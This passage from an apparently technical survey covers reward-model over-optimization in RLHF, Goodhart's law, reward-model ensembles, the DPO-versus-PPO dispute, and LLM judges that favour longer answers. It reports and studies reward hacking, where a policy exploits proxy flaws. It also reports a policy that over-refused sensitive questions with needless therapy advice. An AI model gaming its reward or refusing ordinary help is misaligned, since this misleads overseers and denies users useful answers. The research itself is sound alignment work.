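Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could withstand more optimization and reached higher peaks. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did.

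In these experiments, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, much like ending the run early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

They also found that KL divergence from the starting policy can't be used to compare how much different methods optimize, because RL moved much further from that policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that RL on tasks such as summarization could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per question to reach the same divergence.

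### Goodhart's law and four ways a proxy fails

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the idea as the familiar saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. Attempts to formalize the saying mathematically have often used RL, because the best-known cases of reward hacking in AI came from RL.

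El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimizing the proxy is useless for the real goal and strong when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the proxy's error, meaning how often the proxy is very wrong.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues used the same four to interpret their curves.

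Regressional failure comes from noise. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get better players than a coach who drafts at random, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

When the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, 80% of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. This share stays the same however far optimization goes, so this kind of noise inflates the proxy score but never makes the true score fall. Something else must therefore explain the falling gold curves.

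Gao and colleagues thought it was mostly extremal failure, in which optimization pushes the policy toward answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores as answers grow well past the length that helps readers. A larger proxy would presumably extrapolate better, which fits its smaller β.

In causal failure, the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Adversarial failure requires a policy that deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues believed their models were too weak to do this and cautioned against extrapolating their equations to systems that could.

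### Splitting the preference data

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimization with human data and no gold model. They split their crowdworkers' comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimized policies against one model and graded them with the other. This resembles holding out test items in NLP, except that Bai and colleagues used the held-out data to train the grading model.

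The two reward models gave the policy similar scores early in training, but after about 150,000 training samples, the model used for training scored it higher than the other did. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

The second reward model can detect only mistakes that the first doesn't share. Both learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, who did little fact-checking, so both could overrate a confident falsehood. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the two might fail together. The figure of 150,000 is not a safe limit, because quality may have started to suffer earlier without the scores separating. Crowdworkers who compared versions of a policy from different stages of training found that it had improved, but less than the reward model predicted.

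A more visible failure occurred earlier in the project, when many policies responded to any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated advice to seek therapy or other professional help. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. A policy can score well on harmlessness by declining to engage, which is easier to learn than giving good help. The combined reward could keep rising after one of its parts had passed the useful range, and the researchers identified the imbalance by plotting the two scores separately.

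### Why neither field's usual evidence shows the peak

In RLHF, a learning curve shows the proxy's score instead of a true one such as a game score, and a policy can raise its proxy score even if its answers don't improve. Both OpenAI and Anthropic found that the proxy score rose roughly linearly with d, so the curve doesn't show where quality peaked. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a recurring pattern in RLHF runs, in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

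A benchmark score for the finished model has a different weakness, because it is only one point on the curve. In the invented example above, best-of-6 and best-of-22,000 have almost the same gold score, even though the first would benefit from more optimization and the second has had far too much. We can't tell these cases apart from the final score alone. If the benchmark covers the damaged quality, the score may show that something went wrong, but not when during optimization it happened.

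To find the peak, developers have to save versions of the policy throughout training, as reinforcement learning researchers do for a learning curve, and score each one with a judge that was not used in the training, as NLP researchers do with held-out tests. The gold model made it practical to repeat this for dozens of proxies.

### The gold model is not a person

An example in Gao and colleagues' appendix shows how far a gold model can be from human judgment. They asked a policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and selected answers with a 12-million-parameter proxy. Among ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

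The researchers included the example to show that results for single questions are noisier than averages. The gold score, which was supposed to represent the true reward, was also higher for a wrong answer than for the right one, so it did not reveal an error that anyone who knows the riddle would notice.

The gold model and its proxies were also closely related, since all were GPT-3 models and the proxies learned entirely from the gold model's labels. If both overrate the same kind of answer, a policy can exploit the fault and the experiment will record an improvement. Gao and colleagues listed this correlation as a reason their findings might not carry over to real settings. It probably makes their curves too optimistic. The lack of noise in the labels probably does too, since the gold model always labeled the same pair the same way, while human labelers often disagree.

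People's labels can also differ from what people want. Labelers may choose an answer that only appears to meet their needs, as the evaluators did in 2017 with the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object. A gold model trained on such labels would learn the same mistake, and the experiments could not measure it.

These objections cast more doubt on the exact numbers than on the rise and fall of the curves. Human ratings had already risen and then fallen in the 2020 summarization experiment, and Gao and colleagues saw similar curves in a second setting, in which a model answers questions by searching the web. But a developer who trains on human labels can't use an experiment with a gold model to predict where the peak will be.

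### Fresh labels and ensembles

Collecting new labels during training had prevented the endless rally in Pong, and Anthropic retrained its reward models for the same reason. Gao and colleagues used their RL equation to estimate the benefit of retraining. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score rises by β·d·ln k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it must fail for very large k. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization with diminishing gains.

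A cheaper remedy is to train several reward models on the same labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. RL researchers had used seeds to measure luck, and here the differences between seeds became part of the reward. The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores:

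mean: the average of the five scores

worst case: the lowest of the five scores

uncertainty-weighted: the average − λ × the variance

Suppose four reward models give a bad answer 2 points and the fifth, which has a flaw, gives it 7. The mean is 3, the worst case is 2 and, with λ at 0.5, the uncertainty-weighted score is 1. A better answer that all five score at 2.5 gets 2.5 under every rule, so only the mean ranks the bad answer higher.

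Coste and colleagues tested this with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious rules eliminated over-optimization, and final gold scores rose by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance. The penalty was more useful here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the ensemble had already reduced over-optimization, so a small penalty was enough.

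Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tried one model with three output layers, each producing its own score. With a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the single model did about as well as three separate models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They confirmed that ensembles reduce over-optimization, and found that reward models pretrained with different seeds made better ensembles than those that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. But the ensembles did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking, because every member made the same error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the policy approaches the optimum for the average reward model. If that average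 is biased, the policy learns the biased preference.

This also suggests caution about Coste and colleagues' claim that ensembles practically eliminate over-optimization. Their evidence was mainly scores from a gold model, which can't reveal errors it shares with the ensemble. Ensembles help against errors that vary by chance between training runs, but they do little about errors learned from labelers who consistently reward the wrong thing.

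### Training without a separate reward model

Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) adjust the policy directly on people's choices, so there is no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimization still occurs. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven settings for how far the policy could move. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the reference summaries.

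Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. When the policy could move far from its starting point, it often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' RL equation fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n equation, fitted about equally well, so the data support the rise and fall but don't establish a particular formula. The judge was again a model, GPT-4, whose preferences may have differed from people's.

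Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the training data, which don't determine how much probability the policy should give to answers outside them. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss depends only on how likely the policy makes A relative to B. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B minimizes the loss, but so does one that puts all its probability on C, an answer nobody judged. Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers. In the researchers' small artificial task, all three methods moved probability to answers that were not in the data.

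### Results with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with more recent models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model of the problem, in which the highest achievable gain grows roughly as

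√(the smaller of ln M and KL)

Moving the policy further from its starting point doesn't help and may hurt when comparisons are scarce, and extra comparisons are wasted if the policy can't move far. The rule suggests letting the KL budget grow with ln M. Preference data also looks like a slow way to improve a model under this rule. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

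The peaks in their experiments followed this pattern closely. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

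There is less evidence on whether larger policies exploit a reward model more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and true reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both. In other RL experiments, more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite with DPO, where the 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than the smallest one. But DPO uses the same network as both policy and implicit reward model, so the larger model may have over-optimized less because its implicit reward was more accurate, as was the case with Gao and colleagues' larger proxy reward models.

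## Direct preference optimization and the dispute over reinforcement learning

OpenAI and Anthropic trained their assistants by fitting a reward model and then running PPO against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers could skip both steps. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly with the kind of loss that others had used to fit reward models. Christopher Manning co-wrote both this paper and the 2010 study of translation systems tuned to different metrics.

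### From a reward to a policy

RLHF maximizes the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ref(y|x)], the reward minus the penalty for drift. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization. Training must now make the average of

log[π(y|x) / ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β

as small as possible. This equals the log of π(y|x) divided by ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Those products don't add up to 1 over all possible answers, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

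best policy(y|x) = ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Training then minimizes the KL divergence between π and this distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy can't affect. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the optimal policy is this distribution. If the starting model writes two answers equally often, one scores 0.2 higher than the other, and β is 0.1, the optimal policy writes the better answer e² (about 7.4) times as often as the worse one.

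Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work. It was hard to use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 answers of ten tokens alone. Their new idea was to solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[best policy(y|x) / ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Writing π for the policy in training leaves

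P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log[π(A|x) / ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / ref(B|x)])

In direct preference optimization, the policy's own probabilities replace the reward model's scores. Training with the reward model's usual loss then becomes ordinary binary classification.

At the start of training, the policy is the starting model, so both log ratios are zero, the predicted probability of the person's choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the gradient has size β × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 for each answer's log-probability, upward for the chosen answer and downward for the rejected one. If, for simplicity, a step of size 10 changes those two log-probabilities directly, the chosen answer becomes e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as before, and the rejected one 0.61 times as likely. The gap inside the sigmoid is now 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1, which raises the predicted probability of the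 person's choice to 52.5% and lowers the loss to 0.64. A real step changes the network's weights, so it also shifts the probabilities of answers that nobody compared.

The factor (1 − predicted probability) makes updates large for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and small for pairs it already ranks correctly. Without this weighting, raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones could ruin the model. One model trained this way summarized a Reddit post mostly by repeating the word "when".

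### A fixed dataset and a supervised loss

DPO was familiar work for NLP researchers. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as alignment in a "supervised learning-like fashion". A developer can download a public set of comparisons, hold some out, and track the loss on them, as in any other classification task. The loss takes fewer than ten lines of code. PPO has to generate new answers throughout training, and it typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, the starting model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the reward of an unfinished answer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable.

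DPO was also much faster to train. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained 13-billion-parameter models on about 61,000 comparisons. PPO took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. They attribute DPO's popularity among developers of open models, such as Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct, to its ease of use. A small laboratory had good reason to prefer DPO whatever field its members came from, so the method's spread is only weak evidence that NLP's habits were responsible.

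Because the dataset is fixed, no new judgments correct the policy as it changes. Christiano and colleagues had found the same drawback in Pong.

### Two standards of proof in one paper

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO as RL researchers would, on a task with a known true reward. They trained GPT-2 to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the training comparisons and the true reward. They made 22 training runs, mostly varying how far each method let the policy move from the starting model. After every 100 steps, they measured the average true reward and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. Plotting reward against KL divergence shows how much reward a method gets for a given amount of change. DPO got more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

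That last result is odd because the two methods have the same objective. PPO must have stopped short of the optimum, and better settings might have brought it closer. The researchers had already tuned PPO and improved on a public implementation, so the baseline was not deliberately weak. But they ran each setting only once, so the plot doesn't show how much chance contributed to the result.

Summaries of Reddit posts had no true reward to measure, so the researchers used GPT-4 to judge how often each method's summaries beat the reference summaries. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. When GPT-4 compared DPO and PPO directly, the result depended on the wording of its instructions. Asked only which summary better covered the important points, it chose DPO's 47% of the time. Asked to consider conciseness as well, it chose DPO's 54% of the time. The researchers needed human judgments to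 decide which wording to trust. People chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time, so the researchers reasonably used the second wording for their main results.

The paper has no working PPO model to compare with DPO in dialogue. The researchers tried a public one but found no prompt or setting at which it outperformed a base model without preference training. They instead used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. One of the paper's sample judgments also gives reason for caution about GPT-4 as a judge. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model rambled but gave the right answer, and GPT-4 preferred the reply "11", which it called direct and accurate.

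### Four more comparisons

Other researchers soon compared the methods and disagreed about which worked best. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO beat DPO on every task they tested. Ivison and colleagues also put PPO ahead, but by less than a point on average. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that versions of REINFORCE, the 1992 algorithm that translation researchers had used, outperformed PPO. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested seventeen algorithms and placed DPO and REINFORCE, but not PPO, in the leading group.

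| Study | Tasks | Judge | Tuning | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Dialogue, safety, programming | Reward models; GPT-4 on 100 prompts; a small human check; test cases for code | Batch size for DPO; three added techniques for PPO | One result per method |
| Ivison and colleagues | 11 benchmarks, after training on five datasets | Mostly automatic scoring, some GPT-4 | Pilot searches for both methods | One result per method and dataset |
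| Ahmadian and colleagues | Reddit summaries, dialogue | GPT-4 on 1,000 prompts | "Somewhat limited", according to Spangher and colleagues | One result per method |
| Spangher and colleagues | Reddit summaries, dialogue | A 7-billion-parameter model on 200 prompts | Three values for each of three settings, for every algorithm | Over 3,500, spread across settings |

### How much work went into PPO

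Xu and colleagues showed most clearly that the implementation of PPO could decide the result. They trained a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems and counted a problem as solved if one of five attempts passed the tests. On introductory problems, the model solved 38.6% before any RL. A basic version of PPO reduced this to 18.0%. Rescaling the reward differences within each batch, a standard technique in RL, brought it back to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Also letting the reference model in the KL penalty slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

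An iterative form of DPO, trained on the model's own programs, solved 34.2% of the same problems. This was far better than the basic PPO but worse than the improved PPO, so a paper's conclusion would have depended on which version it compared with DPO. The last technique, a moving reference model, also makes the comparison less equal because it allows more total drift than the fixed reference model in DPO's derivation.

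Some important details have little to do with the algorithm as its inventors described it. Huang and colleagues, who rebuilt OpenAI's summarization work, list more than 20. One is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same policy gives the same answer different probabilities each time. PPO limits its updates by comparing new probabilities with old ones, so dropout can make the policy appear to have changed when it hasn't. It also makes the KL penalty unreliable. Another detail is which token the reward is taken from. In one of their examples, the reward model's output was 0.65 at the end-of-text token but −4.87 at the first token of the answer. Its outputs before the end were almost always negative and had no useful meaning.

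Ivison and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to speed up PPO by generating 512 answers at a time instead of 64. The program calculated some probabilities with a slightly outdated policy, which severely destabilized training. After they fixed this, the larger batches cut training from 60 hours to 12 but lowered the average benchmark score by 0.6 points, almost as much as the 0.7-point advantage they found for PPO over DPO.

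Huang and colleagues responded to this fragility by using one learning rate for every stage of training, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate rate for each stage. They also kept the failed runs from their four seeds in the analysis. These choices make it harder to get a good result by searching until something works, but they don't show that the chosen rate is equally good for every method, as a comparison of algorithms requires.

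### The return of REINFORCE

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that much of PPO's complexity addresses a problem that doesn't arise when fine-tuning language models. RL researchers designed PPO for agents that start with random behavior, and a single bad update can ruin such an agent's policy. A fine-tuned language model, by contrast, already puts most of its probability on a few sensible next words. In their experiments, PPO's limit on the size of updates took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did not worsen the results.

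In their view, older reports that REINFORCE was too noisy for language came from models with weak starting points. One co-author, Julia Kreutzer, had already defended RL for translation in her 2021 reply to Choshen and colleagues. Their preferred variant, RLOO, writes k answers to each request and uses the other answers as the baseline for each one:

weight of answer i = reward of answer i − average reward of the other k − 1 answers

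If four answers receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, their weights are −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely, without a value model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each model's answer to the one in the dataset.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
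| RLOO, four answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with a running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

REINFORCE with the simpler baseline beat PPO in every comparison but lost to DPO on dialogue. PPO's 32% win rate with the Llama model looks more like a failed run than a limit of the algorithm, since its answers averaged only 16.5 tokens. RLOO's averaged 60.6 and DPO's 104.4, and a model judge biased toward long answers would widen the gaps in win rate. The researchers selected each model's best version by its reward on the test prompts, then measured win rates on the same prompts. They didn't check the win rates against human judgments.

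The evidence that PPO has unnecessary parts is stronger than the evidence about which method is best. Researchers removed those parts one at a time and compared each version with an otherwise similar one, and the reward stayed the same or rose slightly.

### Which tests counted

Ivison's 0.7-point average covers six categories that point in different directions:

| Category | PPO's lead over DPO, in points |
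|---|---|
| Coding | 2.9 |
| Safety | 2.3 |
| Reasoning | 1.3 |
| Instruction following | 0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

Without the coding and safety tests, DPO would have led PPO by about 0.3 points. Almost all of PPO's safety lead came from one training set, votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena. Training on those votes made both models less safe, but DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's only to 79.4. On the other four datasets, the safety scores differed by less than a point.

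The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across 14 datasets, the average score of a DPO model ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Ivison and colleagues also rank data quality first and the algorithm second. They write that DPO did better in a follow-up with a Llama 3 model, but their table shows PPO ahead by 64.9 to 64.1.

The best point to stop training also depended on the benchmark. When they trained their best PPO model for three passes through the data, its score from a GPT-4 judge kept rising, but its ability to follow precisely checkable instructions peaked after half a pass and its score on school mathematics peaked after one.

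Xu's programming tasks also favored PPO by giving it a true reward of the kind RL researchers are used to. A program earned 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. On the hardest set of problems, DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset and solved none, while PPO's success rate was 22.4%. This is a serious failure, but it is weak evidence about learning from human preferences, where nobody has such a reward.

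Their safety experiment is closer to ordinary RLHF and supports a more specific criticism, that DPO seems to do worse when the policy's answers differ from those in the dataset. When the starting model had been trained on unrelated data, the DPO model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time and the PPO model 99.5%. First fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the comparison dataset raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Several rounds of DPO on newly generated answers raised it to 99.9%, though these models were still less helpful than PPO's. PPO avoids some of the harm from this mismatch because it applies the KL penalty to the answers the policy is currently generating.

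### Small margins and unreliable judges

Several of these wins are small enough to be due to chance. With GPT-4 as the judge, Xu's PPO model beat the DPO model on 42 of 100 dialogue prompts, lost on 30 and tied on 28. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five. Human raters also favored the PPO model, 45% to 29%, but they agreed with GPT-4 on only 60% of the comparisons.

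Ivison and colleagues found PPO's 0.7-point lead over DPO statistically significant, but did not show how much scores vary between repeated runs. Their paper reports PPO's average on the best dataset as 62.2 in one table and 61.7 in another, for what it describes as the same setup. If runs ordinarily differ by that half-point, a 0.7-point lead on any one dataset is weak evidence that PPO is better. The main evidence is that PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets.

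Spangher and colleagues tuned algorithms more fairly than anyone before them. They gave every algorithm the same computing budget and number of settings to try, and they consulted the methods' inventors about which settings to vary. This answers the complaint about "tune-and-report" in RL, since no method can win just because its author searched longest. But an equal search doesn't suit every method equally well. Xu's PPO improved through three techniques that a search over three settings might never include. The best models also tended to use the lowest learning rates, so better settings may lie outside the range they searched.

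The weakest part of the evaluation was the judge, which the researchers estimated was right 70% of the time. If its mistakes favor neither side, a model that truly wins 60% of comparisons appears to win 54%, and one that wins 70% appears to win 58%. With 200 prompts, the margin of error on each figure is about 7 points, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two models. The researchers chose which runs to judge using the reward and ROUGE, the metric whose scores had stopped matching labelers' preferences once summarizers became good. Some models also earned high rewards while repeating identical outputs.

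The best-performing methods in the study were IPO (a relative of DPO), DPO, REINFORCE, best-of-n training and GRPO, which, like RLOO, uses the average reward of several answers as its baseline. These results come from a 2-billion-parameter model, and the researchers warn that larger ones may behave differently. They are decent evidence that a developer with little time for tuning can do without PPO, but they don't settle which of the simpler methods to use.

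### Is RLHF reinforcement learning?

The researchers in this dispute disagreed on what to call the methods. Huang and colleagues list DPO among "RL-free approaches", while Ivison and colleagues call it "offline RL", meaning RL from a fixed record of past behavior. Ivison's group prefers the name "learning from preference feedback" for the whole field, because the methods don't always involve human feedback or reinforcement learning.

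Ahmadian and colleagues give the best technical reason to doubt that RLHF needs much of RL. In a game, an action changes the situation in ways the agent can't fully predict, and rewards arrive along the way. When a language model writes a word, the only change is that the text is one word longer. The reward comes only once the answer is finished, and it is another model's estimate of what people would choose. One can therefore treat the entire answer as a single action. RL researchers call this a bandit problem, and Kreutzer and others had described translation this way in 2017.

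The KL penalty reduces the problem further. DPO's derivation shows that the best policy is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted, so it can't produce an answer that the starting model gave zero probability. The agent that discovered the lagoon in CoastRunners had no such restriction. But the penalty can be weaker than it seems. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 2 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^20, or almost 500 million.

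On the other side, a bandit problem is still a simple RL problem, and Ahmadian and colleagues present their method as RL. PPO and REINFORCE train on answers the policy has just generated, so the data changes as the policy learns, whereas a supervised classifier's outputs don't determine its training data. Through this feedback, the policy can come to exploit flaws in the reward model, but new judgments can also correct the policy.

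Each view leads to different tests. Someone who regards preference training as supervised learning can settle for accuracy on held-out comparisons, while someone who regards it as RL will also want new answers sampled throughout training, repeated runs and a report of the tuning effort. The bandit view justifies grading one answer at a time, but a reply affects what the user asks next, so this can miss harm that builds up over many turns.

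I think it is useful to distinguish methods by whether they learn from new answers the policy generates. RL's tests are necessary for methods that do, whatever they are called, and still worth running on methods that don't, because DPO can over-optimize without generating any answers during training.

By 2025 the two camps had moved closer together. The version of DPO in Spangher's comparison collected new preferences during training, so its high rank is evidence for an online method, not for the fixed-dataset version of 2023. DPO had not ended interest in RL either, since Lambert's textbook cites several RL algorithms for language models published in 2025, including DAPO and group sequence policy optimization. Theorists also kept questioning the equivalence that DPO rests on. One example is the ICLR 2026 paper "Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it", cited in *Understanding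 the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025). An estimator is misspecified when the models it can choose from don't include the right one. DPO's derivation allows the policy to be any probability distribution, but a real network can represent only some of them.

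## Chat leaderboards and the preference for longer answers

Several of the studies that compared DPO with PPO asked GPT-4 which of two answers was better. This practice spread in 2023, when researchers began to use preference itself as a benchmark. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a benchmark because tests such as MMLU could hardly distinguish a chat assistant from its base model, although people strongly preferred the assistant. In one example, the models had to explain how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. The base model LLaMA-13B repeated phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna-13B, the same model fine-tuned on conversations, gave three clear examples.

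MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, math and roleplay. GPT-4 grades every answer from 1 to 10, and the average is the model's score. AlpacaEval uses 805 fixed instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Chatbot Arena is a website where members of the public ask their own questions and vote on the answers.

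### Checking the model judge against people

Zheng and colleagues tested their judge against human judgment, as translation researchers had done with BLEU. They collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures for the first question of each pair were 66% and 63%. Developers most need a judge when two models are close in quality, but agreement in those cases was only about 70%, compared with close to 100% when one model was much better.

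"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for systematic errors in language models used as judges. When GPT-4 compared two similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, usually because it favored whichever came first. The paper therefore counted a win only if an answer won in both positions. To test for a bias toward length, the paper took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, but the data were too limited to establish that it favors itself.

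On math problems, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes even though it could solve the problem when asked separately. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem first and was then given that solution for reference.

A comparison of differently trained models gives another reason for caution about MT-Bench:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
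| LLaMA-7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, small selection | 4.8 million tokens | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million tokens | 47.1 | 6.00 |

About 3,000 conversations were enough to teach the model a style that GPT-4 rated highly. Training on 77 times as much data raised its MMLU score by almost 10 points but its MT-Bench score by only 0.05. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommended using both kinds of test.

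### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024.

Averaging each model's wins would be unfair to models that faced strong opponents. The operators instead fit the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that developers use to train reward models, to all the votes at once. It finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. They publish the ratings on the Elo scale, which Anthropic had also used, so any lead in points corresponds to a predicted win rate:

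| Rating lead | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Two models can therefore be several places apart on the leaderboard even though voters barely distinguish them.

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by having graduate students judge a sample of the same comparisons. The students spent three to five minutes on each and looked up the facts. They agreed with the public 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Against the much weaker Llama-2-13B, the public chose GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the time, while the two students judging those comparisons chose it 89% and 87% of the time. The researchers expected most voters to be hobbyists and AI researchers, and noted that their study covered helpfulness but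 not safety.

### How much of the improvement was length

OpenAI found in 2020 that length accounted for part of its summarizer's win rate. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured the effect in chat-style tasks. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three public datasets and grouped answers of similar length from before and after training, so any rise in reward within a group had to come from something other than length. They then repeated the training with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language models acting as simulated annotators compared the resulting answers with the starting model's.

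| Dataset | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |

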